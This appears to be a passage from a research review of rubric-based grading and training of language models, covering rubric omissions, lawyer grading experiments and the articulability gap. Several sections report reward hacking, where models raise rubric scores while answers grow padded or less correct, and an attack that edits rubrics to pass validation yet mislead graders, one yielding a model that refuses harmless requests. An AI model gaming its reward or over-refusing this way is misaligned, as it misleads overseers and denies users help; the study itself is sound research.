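Under the rules, each criterion must be correct, test one thing, contain all the information a grader needs, and have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on. The full list must avoid duplicates and cover "all aspects of a perfect response".

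One question is how to keep a liquidity ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock without a forced sale of assets. The rubric gives 10 points for the correct formula, 10 for at least three numerical warning signs and 7 for recommending loans arranged in advance. Someone who knows little about banking could apply most of these criteria. The rubric also gives 10 points for naming all four steps to take after a warning, so an answer that names only three gets none of those points.

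In the final check, experts judged whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, and they agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. This is good evidence that the rubrics contain few mistakes, but no evidence that they are complete, because the experts voted only on criteria that were already there. Suppose a perfect answer to a tax question has 25 important features, and the rubric lists 16 of them plus one irrelevant one. An expert who rejects only the irrelevant one agrees with 94% of the criteria, but the rubric covers only 64% of the important features. Deleting half the criteria from every rubric at random would not change the expected level of agreement.

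The second expert may well have added things that the author forgot, but the 93.9% doesn't measure that either. A more direct test would have two experts independently write rubrics for the same question. If each lists 16 criteria and only 8 appear on both lists, there are probably more that neither thought of. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Here the estimate would be 16 × 16 / 8 = 32 criteria, of which the two experts together found 24. This method assumes that every criterion is equally easy to think of, and it can't count anything that neither expert could have put into words.

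Akyürek and colleagues separately tested whether graders apply the criteria consistently. Two experts and three models graded answers to 101 of the questions. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. o4-mini, the model the researchers chose as their grader, averaged 0.60 with the experts, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. But the two experts still disagreed fairly often about whether an answer met criteria that were supposed to be objective.

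### Defects in finished rubrics

In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) looked directly for omissions. Three experts read 85 rubrics from five collections and sorted the faults they found into eight kinds. People wrote the rubrics in two of the collections, which covered following complex instructions and writing research reports. Automated methods produced the rest. The table gives the percentage of rubrics with each fault.

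| Fault | Written by people | Generated automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Vague terms such as "clear" or "appropriate" | 52.6 | 86.7 |
| Several requirements bundled together | 26.3 | 60.0 |
| Facts to check, but no source to check them against | 42.1 | 46.7 |
| Wrong goal, or needlessly strict demands | 63.2 | 20.0 |
| Missing criteria | 47.4 | 36.7 |
| Full marks available without a better answer | 0.0 | 13.3 |
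| Similar scores for good and bad answers | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| The same requirement counted twice | 26.3 | 23.3 |

Nearly half the rubrics that people wrote were missing a criterion, compared with about 37% of the generated ones. These percentages are consistent with 9 of 19 human-written rubrics and 11 of 30 generated ones, which are too few to show a difference between the two groups. The experts were fairly consistent, with any two of them agreeing 87% of the time about whether a rubric had this fault.

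The figure probably understates how much the rubrics left out. Qi and colleagues counted a criterion as missing only if the question implied a requirement that a grader could check. A lawyer might mark down a letter because its tone would alarm the client, but if the question didn't mention tone, leaving it out of the rubric wouldn't count as an omission.

The most common fault in the rubrics people wrote was asking for the wrong thing or being too strict. An expert with one good answer in mind may write criteria that describe that answer and penalise other good ones. The experts agreed least about this fault, so part of the 63.2% may reflect how strict the experts themselves were.

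Rubrics with more faults also matched people's preferences slightly less often. Where Qi and colleagues had human preferences to compare against, the generated rubrics that led a grader to disagree with people averaged 3.66 faults, compared with 3.15 for the others. The correlation was only 0.16, so the number of faults only weakly predicts how well a particular rubric will work.

### Lawyers who graded with and without a rubric

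Another way to test a rubric is to compare how well people tell better answers from worse ones with and without it. This needs a definition of "better" that favours neither method. If researchers defined the better answer by rubric score, the rubric would automatically come out ahead, and defining it by people's preferences would give preferences the same advantage.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, avoided this by deliberately producing answers of different quality. They took 30 tasks from a private test belonging to Harvey, a legal AI company, such as analysing a court order or revising a clause in a client's favour. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed it. Yang and colleagues asked the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to answer each task at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The instructions differed only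 in the level they requested on six qualities: depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance.

A lawyer with over 30 years' experience thought the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work. The researchers chose subtle differences so that the task would not be too easy. When another model, GPT-5.4, compared answers from neighbouring levels, it picked the supposedly better one only about two-thirds of the time.

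The graders were 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years' experience. On one task, a lawyer used the rubric to score an answer from each level. On the next, the lawyer saw three such answers in pairs and chose the better one in each pair, a method called comparative judgment. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

| | Rubric scores | Comparative judgment |
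|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Individual comparisons that favoured the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Tasks with "good" above "intermediate" overall | 60% | 93% |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "good" overall | 53% | 83% |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

For the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues combined all the lawyers' judgments on a task into one ranking of the three levels. If $d$ is the number of places by which a level is out of position, the correlation for three levels is

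$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{4}$$

This measure is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed. Random rankings average 0. An average of 0.908 means the lawyers' choices produced the intended order on most tasks, while 0.150 is not much better than random.

The gap between 0.908 and 0.150 is much larger than the gap between 66.9% and 54.2%, although both describe the same judgments, because the first pair of figures comes from pooling many lawyers' judgments. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each of them independently has a 67% chance of picking the better answer, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling did little for the rubric scores, because averaging more scores helps only if the rubric tends to give better answers more points. The 66.9% and 54.2% figures are the relevant ones for anyone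 relying on a single lawyer's opinion, and even at 66.9% a lawyer fails to pick the intended answer about a third of the time.

The rubrics failed mainly because their criteria seldom distinguished between the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on one criterion at a time, the two answers earned the same number of points in about three-quarters of cases. The higher-level answer earned more points in 13% to 14% of cases and fewer in 10% to 12%. If the criterion is whether a memo mentions a certain clause, a mediocre memo can earn the point as easily as an excellent one.

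This looks more like a problem with the rubrics than with how the lawyers applied them. The graders were experienced lawyers, so a weak model grader can't be the explanation. A halo effect from the lawyers' overall impressions would have made the rubric scores follow their preferences more closely. However, the lawyers applied the rubrics somewhat inconsistently. Where several happened to score the same answer, their agreement was only moderate (0.442).

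The contents of the lists support this reading. Yang and colleagues examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and matched 80% of them to the six qualities they had varied, mostly to completeness. A list that mainly checks whether an answer covers certain points can easily miss differences in how deeply answers analyse those points. Harvey supplied these rubrics, and a different set might have done much better, so the experiment shows only that these experts' lists left out much of what separated the answers.

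Another possibility is that the intended order of the three levels was wrong. When GPT-5.4 graded with the rubrics, it gave the levels an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points for good features, which matches the intended order. But it also took off 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points for faults, which left net scores of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. If the "excellent" answers really contained more errors or irrelevant material, the larger deductions were justified. For the lawyers' own scores, leaving out the deductions made little difference.

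### The part that length played

In 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, the answer from the higher level was also the longer one, so a lawyer who just preferred longer answers would have looked like an almost perfect judge of quality.

Yang and colleagues tested this by having 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. They kept the "excellent" answer but generated a new version of the weaker one, which was longer than the excellent answer by about as much as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 1,800. The lawyers chose the excellent answer 70.3% of the time before the change and 43.7% of the time after it.

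To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If $L$ is the part that goes with length and $Q$ is everything else, then

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \qquad\qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

Solving these gives $L$ = 0.133 and $Q$ = 0.070. Length therefore accounts for 0.133 of the original 0.203 advantage over chance, or about 66%. The estimate is rough, and everything else could plausibly account for anywhere from 6% to 57% of the advantage.

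This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. The new versions may also have contained more useful analysis, such as exceptions that the client needs to know about. If the lawyers had been rewarding length alone, they might have chosen the longer answer more often when the difference in length was greater, but they didn't. Still, they preferred the new versions slightly more often than not, even though the instructions that produced those versions still asked for lower quality. Either length swayed the lawyers or the instructions were a poor guide to quality, and both possibilities weaken the headline result.

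On these assumptions, lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57.0% of the time if the two were equally long. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, although the figures aren't directly comparable because nobody scored the lengthened answers with the rubrics. Much of the apparent advantage of comparative judgment may therefore depend on whether length was a valid cue in these memos.

The most experienced lawyers benefited least from comparative judgment, which is another reason for caution. If the method did better because it let lawyers use knowledge they couldn't put into words, the most experienced should have benefited most. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience favoured the higher level 55.7% of the time in comparisons and 50.6% with rubrics, a difference of 5 points compared with 13 for the whole group. There were only seven of them, so this is weak evidence, but it fits better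 with the idea that comparing two answers is easier than scoring one. Senior lawyers may also be less swayed by a memo's length.

One setting controlled all six qualities, so the experiment included no answers that were deep but imprecise, or thorough but muddled, as real work often is. Yang and colleagues tried such mixtures only with GPT-5.4 as the grader, and it still did better with comparisons (58%) than with rubrics (45%). All eight models they tested as graders also did better with comparisons, but models may favour long answers too.

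### How much of a preference fits into words

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, by Alexander Spangher and colleagues, measures how accurately written criteria predict choices that people had already made. The researchers collected 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including mathematics, law, journalism and fiction, and set 42 prediction tasks. They did not manipulate the quality of the texts. Some tasks were to predict gatekeepers' decisions, such as which papers a conference accepted. Others were to predict which texts experts picked as the best from a pool, as in awarding a prize, or which ones crowds favored, as in upvotes for short stories on Reddit.

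For each task they built three kinds of predictor:

- The *verifiable* model uses only features a program can check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.
- The *articulated* model adds criteria in words, which a language model applies to each text. For stories, these include "micro-tension keeps pages turning".
- The *full* model trains on the texts themselves and people's choices, as well as the scores on the criteria, so it can learn patterns nobody has described.

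The articulability gap is the difference in accuracy between the full model and the articulated one. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen preferred text a higher score than a randomly chosen other text. Guessing gives 0.5. For story upvotes, the articulated model reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The articulated share of what the full model could predict is therefore

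$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} = \frac{0.165}{0.292} \approx 57\%$$

A footnote in the paper misprints this formula with the full model in both the numerator and the denominator, which would make every share 100%. The percentages in the text match the version above.

The gap would mean little if the researchers had not searched thoroughly for criteria. They used four automated methods to propose them. In one, a language model is given texts with their outcomes and asked what distinguishes the winners, and the process then returns to the examples that the criteria got wrong. For story upvotes, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the articulated model's AUC from 0.607 to 0.665.

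To estimate what further searching would add, they used a version of the ecologists' method for counting fish. If the last round of searching improved the AUC by $G$, and a fraction $\mu$ of the criteria it proposed were new, the estimated limit on further improvement is

$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

This limit is the total gain from all later rounds if each adds $\mu$ times as much as the one before. For example, if the last round raised the AUC by 0.004 and a quarter of its proposals were new, later rounds could add at most about 0.0013. For the stories, the projected maximum was 0.668, barely above the 0.665 already reached. The researchers tested the method by cutting off seven searches at a total of 30 points, and the gain after each point stayed within the limit.

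The estimate assumes that the most useful criteria usually turn up first. It also covers only criteria that these four methods could have proposed. Even if the methods keep producing the same criteria, that doesn't prove there are no others. An experienced fiction editor might name one that none of the methods would ever suggest.

The full model could also have an unfair advantage. If stories posted at a busy time of day attract more votes and the text reveals the posting time, the model will learn that clue, which has nothing to do with the writing. The researchers searched for such spurious features, for instance by scrambling a text and checking whether a suspicious feature still predicted the votes. They then removed each one from the texts, compared only texts that shared it, or subtracted its effect from the scores. To test their detection methods, they planted false clues, such as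 a footnote mark on 55% of the successful jokes and 15% of the others, and detected them all.

For story upvotes, controlling for up to 70 spurious features lowered the full model's AUC by about 0.05, with a projected floor of 0.73. Pairing that floor with the articulated model's ceiling of 0.668 raises the articulated share from 57% to 73%. This calculation is deliberately harsh, and the two projections may not be strictly comparable, but a gap remains. Its size depends heavily on which features count as spurious. A language model made some of those decisions, and whether a feature such as length is irrelevant or part of good writing is as debatable for stories as for legal memos.

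Other explanations accounted for less of the gap. Rewriting the criteria for the model that applied them added at most 0.05, and an ideal grader would have added an estimated 0.031 at most. More flexible ways of combining the criteria made no difference, so the problem was not just that adding them up is too simple.

The gap also affected which texts the models chose. Spangher and colleagues looked at groups where people had preferred one item and the two models picked different ones. For citations of academic papers, the full model's pick matched people's choice 4.4 times as often as the articulated model's. For story upvotes, it matched 1.5 times as often.

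### Experts, crowds and jokes

Selections by experts had a larger articulated share than crowd votes. For academic papers, the articulated share was 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. In creative writing, magazine-style "best of" lists showed no gap. Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision (correlation 0.46).

Experts who award a prize often have to defend their choice to each other, which may lead them to favour reasons they can state, while people in a crowd can vote without agreeing on reasons. The crowd's votes may also combine several tastes, although giving each subfield its own model didn't close the gap in the eight tasks where the researchers tried it. Spangher and colleagues connect the finding with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, but a correlation across 28 very different tasks can't show that such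 knowledge is the cause.

Shares for individual tasks also need care because the denominator can be small. If the full model's AUC is only 0.55 and the articulated model's is 0.53, the share is 60%, but an error of 0.01 in the articulated model's AUC would change it by 20 points. Expert selections were often the hardest to predict, so some of their shares may be unstable. Across all tasks, however, predictability had almost no correlation with the size of the relative gap.

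Written criteria captured about 85% of what the full model could predict about upvotes for jokes on Reddit, although the researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to articulate. Useful criteria included misdirection followed by a reveal.

What the articulated model misses may still be possible to put into words. Two people read 50 texts per task that the full model rated highly and the articulated model did not. The shared features they described included clear writing, a twist and novelty. A rubric could easily include "is original", but a grader who reads one story at a time can't know whether its idea is new, whereas the full model has trained on thousands of others. Some of the gap may therefore come from what the grader hasn't read rather than from criteria missing from the list.

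The study predicts which answers people prefer rather than which are correct. One mathematics task was to predict which answer the asker would accept. Programs that checked formulas and proofs reached an AUC of at most 0.55, while criteria written in words reached about 0.65. Askers apparently considered more than correctness, so a predictor of their choices could favour a well-explained wrong answer over a correct one that is hard to follow.

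No specialist wrote a rubric for any of the tasks. The automated methods assembled the criteria, partly from 53,413 criteria that earlier work had collected from published rubrics, professional guidance and online communities' rules. The gap therefore measures what these methods missed, which may be more or less than a good editor or mathematician would leave out. Spangher and colleagues decline to call the remainder tacit knowledge and say only that they have ruled out some other explanations.

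### Graders that miss deliberate damage

Researchers can test a grading system by worsening an answer it has already scored. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu did this in *RubricRobustness* with HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, and WildBench, which has more general questions. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted sentences at random or added irrelevant ones.

Scores fell sharply as the researchers reversed the meaning of more sentences. Padding had much less effect, and they often had to alter more than 35% of the sentences before the score dropped by a quarter. In its summary for general readers, *RubricRobustness* says that graders often failed to penalise "answers stuffed with irrelevant filler".

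The weak response to padding may come from the rubric rather than the grader. Suppose an answer about chest pain scores 0.7 and someone inserts a paragraph about gardening. The answer still includes the advice to go to hospital and the question about how long the pain has lasted. Unless the rubric penalises irrelevant material, a perfect grader would have to give it 0.7 again. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend such tests to check a rubric's coverage. A doctor judging the answer as a whole would presumably notice the gardening paragraph, even if no doctor had thought to write a criterion against irrelevant material.

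A researcher can isolate the grader's own errors only by making an answer worse on something a criterion mentions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* describes such an experiment with HealthBench. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and another meant to violate it. The grader passed the first and failed the second, as it should have, in only 37.7% of pairs. A missing criterion can't explain this result, because the grader was given the relevant one.

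That grader was a small, older model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Another small model wrote the answers, and although the researchers checked them, some may not have met or violated the criterion as intended. The grader in PRBench agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, so misapplication on this scale isn't inevitable. But a rubric's wording can still affect grading. Chen and colleagues describe research in which small, natural-looking edits to a rubric consistently shifted graders' preferences in one direction, even though the edits kept the original criteria.

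Using several graders would help if they made different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave three recent language models and two specialised classifiers the same criteria for 5,003 decisions that people had also made. One classifier, Jev, outputs a confidence score with each verdict. When Jev's confidence was highest but its verdict was wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors had been independent.

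When criteria asked for a level on a scale rather than a yes or no, the graders agreed with each other more than with people. On essays by English learners, the three language models chose the same level as the human raters only 14% to 30% of the time, while a typical human rater matched the other raters' average 51% of the time. Jev and all three language models gave lower average ratings than people on six of the seven sets of these criteria.

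Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have shared unstated conventions about how to use the scale. If the raters all understood that an essay with a few slips still deserves a 4, but nobody wrote that down, a grader could follow the rubric exactly and still be too harsh, because the rubric would be missing a criterion. The raters had also worked from the original instructions, whereas the models read a version the researchers had prepared. The other classifier, Perplexity's Decider, matched the raters' essay scores 51% of the time from the same written criteria, so the shortfall varied between graders.

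## What happens when a model is trained on an incomplete list

A rubric that omits something important can still rank answers well. Suppose a medical rubric rewards explaining the possible causes of a symptom and giving advice on home care, but not making the most urgent advice easy to find. People who cover causes and home care carefully usually write clearly too, so answers that score well tend to be clear. The ranking is right only because these habits go together in human writers. Training can weaken that connection in a model, because it rewards only the score.

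### A worked example

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever. An answer earns points for causes, home care and clarity, and its real quality is the sum of the three. The rubric lists only causes and home care. Earning $n$ points for any one of the three takes $n^2$ minutes, so each extra point takes longer than the last.

Ordinary writers spread their time evenly across the qualities. One who spends 12 minutes earns 2 points for each quality, one who spends 27 minutes earns 3, and one who spends 48 minutes earns 4. Their rubric scores are 4, 6 and 8, and their real quality is 6, 9 and 12. The best answer gets the highest rubric score even though the rubric doesn't measure clarity.

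Now take four answers that each took exactly 50 minutes:

| Answer | Causes (listed) | Home care (listed) | Clarity (unlisted) | Rubric score | Real quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

An answer picked at random has, on average, 3 points for clarity and a real quality of 11.5. D, the answer with the highest rubric score, has no points for clarity and a real quality of 10. No other way of using 50 minutes scores higher on the rubric than D, so training that rewards only the rubric score pushes a model towards answers like D.

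The loss depends on the budget being fixed. If training also let the model do 100 minutes' work in 50, it could earn about 7 points for each listed quality and none for clarity. Its real quality would be about 14, higher than that of any answer in the table. A model can therefore improve overall while getting worse at a quality that isn't on the list.

### A proof, and what it assumes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world but gives an agent a proxy, a goal that mentions only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. They assume that:

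- the person's utility $U$ rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it mentions;
- the attributes compete for limited resources, which they write as a constraint $C(s) \le 0$ on the possible states $s$ of the world;
- each attribute has a minimum;
- the agent pursues the same proxy indefinitely and gets as close as possible to its highest value.

If the process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources for something the proxy includes. This happened to clarity in answer D.

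The damage there was small because clarity could fall no lower than zero. The main theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. For any level $u$, the person's utility will end up at or below $u$ if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ is compact for every $u$. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, typically because benefits diminish and costs rise.

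Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content, using the same kind of sum and squared costs as the fever example. Utility rises, levels off, and then falls.

Several of these assumptions may fail for language models. Developers stop training at some point, perhaps while utility is still rising. A yes-or-no criterion also adds no further reward once an answer meets it, whereas the theorem's proxy can always increase. In one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers eventually got full marks on 41.2% of prompts. Once that happens, the model can't raise its score on those prompts by sacrificing other qualities. The model may also face no trade-off if one skill, such as checking facts, improves both listed and unlisted qualities.

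A theorem in *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) describes a case in which the ordinary link survives. Suppose training makes the model satisfy the rubric more often but otherwise keeps it as close as possible to the starting model. Then

$$\text{gain in quality} = (p_1 - p_0)(\mu_{\text{met}} - \mu_{\text{unmet}})$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of answers that satisfy the rubric before and after training, and the $\mu$s are the average quality of the starting model's answers that do and don't satisfy it. If the share rises from 40% to 90%, and the averages are 7 and 5, quality rises by 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. The rubric can omit a great deal and still help, as long as answers that satisfy it are better on average. But this requires the satisfying answers to stay the same kind of answers as before. Real training can discover ways of satisfying a rubric that the starting model almost never used.

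Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest two remedies. The first is for the agent to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that a suitable proxy can rise only when real utility does. The second is for the person to keep updating the proxy to mention whatever currently matters most, which works if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough. Developers can do rough equivalents of both by penalising a model for straying from its starting point and by revising a rubric during training.

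### Models that improved

*Rubrics as Rewards* trained a small model on medical and scientific questions. Its best rubric-based method raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with training on a grader's overall rating from 1 to 10. HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, so it may favour a model trained to satisfy them. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because that benchmark consists of hard multiple-choice science questions with an answer key.

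The researchers also compared rubrics from different sources. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, one trained on rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers scored 35.9%, and one trained on overall ratings scored 23.9%. In tests of omissions, keeping only the "essential" criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while dropping the criteria about pitfalls made no difference.

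Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to plan research, using rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared the original and trained models' plans for 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plan 70.0% of the time overall and 72.5% of the time for soundness, but only 43.7% for clarity and 36.4% for feasibility, mainly because the new plans were more complicated.

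This resembles the fever example, except that efficiency was on the list. The grader had instructions to check that plans were economical in cost and effort, yet it rated them as improving while a stronger grader rated them as getting worse, so at least part of the fault lay in how it applied the criterion.

Plans had grown much longer in early experiments, so the researchers penalised any plan of more than 750 words. They also used the model from step 100 of training, because the stronger grader's scores began to diverge from the training scores at about step 120.

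Training on a list of criteria doesn't always make answers longer, either. When Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model on experts' criteria for following instructions, its average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while its answers became a third shorter. They chose the best version of the model using the same prompts used to measure the gain, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

### Models whose scores rose while their answers got worse

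In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate mistakes by the grader from omissions in the rubric. To detect mistakes, they had three leading language models check the training grader's verdicts. Among the medical criteria that a weak grader newly marked as met, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

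To detect omissions from the rubric, the study compared the model trained with the strong grader against the untrained model. The three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 higher than the untrained model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

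The rubrics were generated automatically, and 90.2% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something. It is much easier to list facts an answer should include than to list every way it could be misleading or bloated. By the same count, 76.1% of HealthBench's weight rewards inclusion, which may help explain why dropping the pitfall criteria made no difference in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

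*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. The researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. The model's score on the detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, about whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria.

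Before training, the researchers had edited answers to see how each change affected the reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

They then kept every criterion and changed only how the grader combined them. When an answer had to meet every criterion in a group to earn credit for that group, the physicians' score after training was 34.9 instead of 26.0. When the grader read the whole list and gave a single score, the physicians' score was 36.7. Making answers 42% shorter barely helped, and penalising the model for moving away from its starting point helped only when the penalty stopped the model from learning.

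This is good evidence that addition causes some of the loss, but changing it recovered only 9 to 11 of the 28 points. Omissions from the list could explain part of the rest, since no criterion penalised burying urgent advice under other material. The effect also depends on the field. The same kind of training made the model better at writing, and judges without a rubric preferred its texts almost every time.

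In both studies, language models made the final judgments. The physicians wrote criteria but didn't read the trained models' answers, so the evidence that experts would agree with those judgments is indirect.

Some evaluators now correct for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes an adjustment that turns a HealthBench score $s$ for an answer of $\ell$ characters into

$$s - c(\ell - 2000)$$

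For the benchmark's hard questions, $c$ is 0.0000784, so every extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by about 8 points out of 100. KMed-31B, a medical model, averaged about 4,100 characters and scored 25.3 after the adjustment. GPT-5.6-sol averaged about 1,700 and scored 41.2. Based on those lengths, KMed-31B would have been slightly ahead without the adjustment, at roughly 42 to 39. The adjustment adds a missing criterion, but a crude one, because it deducts as much for a useful warning as for padding of the same length.

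### Edits that pass validation and still mislead

Developers often check a revised rubric by testing whether a grader that uses it agrees with people's choices on a benchmark. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, show that a rubric can pass this check and mislead the grader elsewhere, which they call rubric-induced preference drift. They searched for such rubrics deliberately:

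1. They started with a standard rubric, which a model grader used to choose the better of two answers.
2. Another model rewrote the rubric to correct the grader's mistakes. The mistakes from the benchmark were real. Those from a second set of prompts, the target, were correct choices that the researchers had labelled as mistakes.
3. They kept only rubrics that did at least as well as the original on benchmark cases held back for this check, and chose the one that did worst on similar cases from the target.

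In the worst case, which concerned harmful content, the grader's agreement with people rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the benchmark but fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on the target, little better than chance. Human readers tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals, so the edited rubrics didn't look defective.

Accidental flaws in a rubric would probably do less damage. When the researchers tuned rubrics only to do well on the benchmark, the effect on the same grader's accuracy on the target ranged from a 4.7-point drop to a 2.4-point gain.

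Ding and colleagues then trained models on the graders' choices, using two other pairs of datasets on which accuracy had dropped by 9.5 and 7.1 points. Another language model compared these models with ones trained under the original rubrics. On the target prompts, the models trained under the edited rubrics won 40.2% and 41.7% of the comparisons. One edited rubric treated not engaging as the safest response, and the model trained under it refused harmless requests.

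Training under the edited rubric also hurt performance on the benchmark prompts. In one case, the trained model won only 23.9% of comparisons there, even though the grader had passed its check on that kind of prompt. A majority vote of three graders recovered at most 3.7 points of the lost accuracy. Validating on another benchmark helped with three of the four pairs of datasets but left the 27.9-point drop unchanged.

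### Training on experts' choices

Developers can avoid the list by training a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices to predict which answers they prefer, and using its predictions as the reward. A reward model can learn cues that the experts never mention, such as urgent advice at the top of an answer.

But *Rubrics as Rewards* warns that reward models need many comparisons and often rely on length, formatting and the biases of the people who made the choices.

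Reward models are also harder to audit than rubrics. Anyone can read the fever rubric and notice that it doesn't mention clarity, but finding out what a reward model responds to takes experiments. Reading a rubric isn't a complete safeguard, though, as the people who liked the edited rubrics showed.

Selecting for a high score from a reward model can also break the correlations that the reward model relies on. If confident answers in its training data were usually correct, it may reward confidence, and a model trained on its scores can learn to sound confident without being correct. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites research by Gao and colleagues in which optimising for one reward model's score past a certain point lowered the score from a better reward model.

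None of these studies trained one model on a group of experts' choices and another on the same experts' rubrics, so it is hard to say whether a rubric's omissions do more harm than the biases in people's choices.

### Combining choices and criteria

One way to use both is to derive the criteria from people's choices. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a model writes a rubric to explain why a person preferred one of two generated images. The researchers keep the rubric only if a grader that uses it makes the same choice. *PReMISE* (2026) adds a repair stage. Selecting criteria by how well they matched people's preferences raised graders' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, and a separate revision made the rubrics harder to fool. If people favour long answers, a rubric derived this way may include "is detailed and extensive", which a developer can see and remove.

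A list of criteria can predict choices without containing the experts' reasons. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), researchers trained a rubric-writing model to produce criteria that distinguished better answers from worse ones. After training, the model's criteria overlapped less with the ones experts had written, by about 4 to 9 points on several measures, but predicted preferences almost as well as before.

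Another approach combines the list with an overall judgment. In *STAR-GRPO* (2026), one model grades each answer with the rubric and another assesses it without one. The gap between the two scores helps determine how much training relies on the rubric score. An independent grader gave the answers higher ratings even though the rubric score fell slightly, from 0.564 to 0.549. But the overall judgment came from a model, so it could reflect experts' unstated cues only if that model had already learned them.

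Experts need a lot of time to make that judgment. The comparison of research plans took 225 hours, and Goel and colleagues ran it only once, after training had finished. A less time-consuming compromise would be to train on the rubric, occasionally show experts a small sample of answers without the rubric, and stop training when they no longer prefer the newer answers. Their unstated cues would then influence when training stops, and the model would have little chance to learn to exploit their biases.

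## Can stated criteria show whether a model reasons correctly?

Researchers measured the articulability gap using readers' votes for short stories, so it is evidence about taste. But a false step in a proof is false no matter how many people like it, so doubts about experts' criteria for reasoning must be supported by evidence about reasoning.

A sceptic could argue like this:

1. When experts state their criteria for sound reasoning, they leave out cues that they use.
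2. Some of those cues detect real errors.
3. Interviews and other methods of elicitation don't recover them.
4. So a model can meet all the stated criteria and still reason wrongly.

Stated criteria can show that a step is wrong even when an expert needed an unstated cue to find it. Suppose a referee notices that an author has suddenly become vague, looks closer and finds an invalid step. She has never told anyone that vagueness makes her suspicious, but her stated criterion, that every step must follow from earlier ones, still rules out the step.

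The sceptic therefore needs examples of errors that the criteria permit. If the criteria forbid the errors, the sceptic can conclude only that a grader who has just the criteria may overlook errors that an expert would find. Mathematics is a good field for distinguishing gaps in the criteria from oversights by the grader, because mathematicians have an unusually clear criterion and researchers have watched them apply it.

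### How mathematicians check proofs

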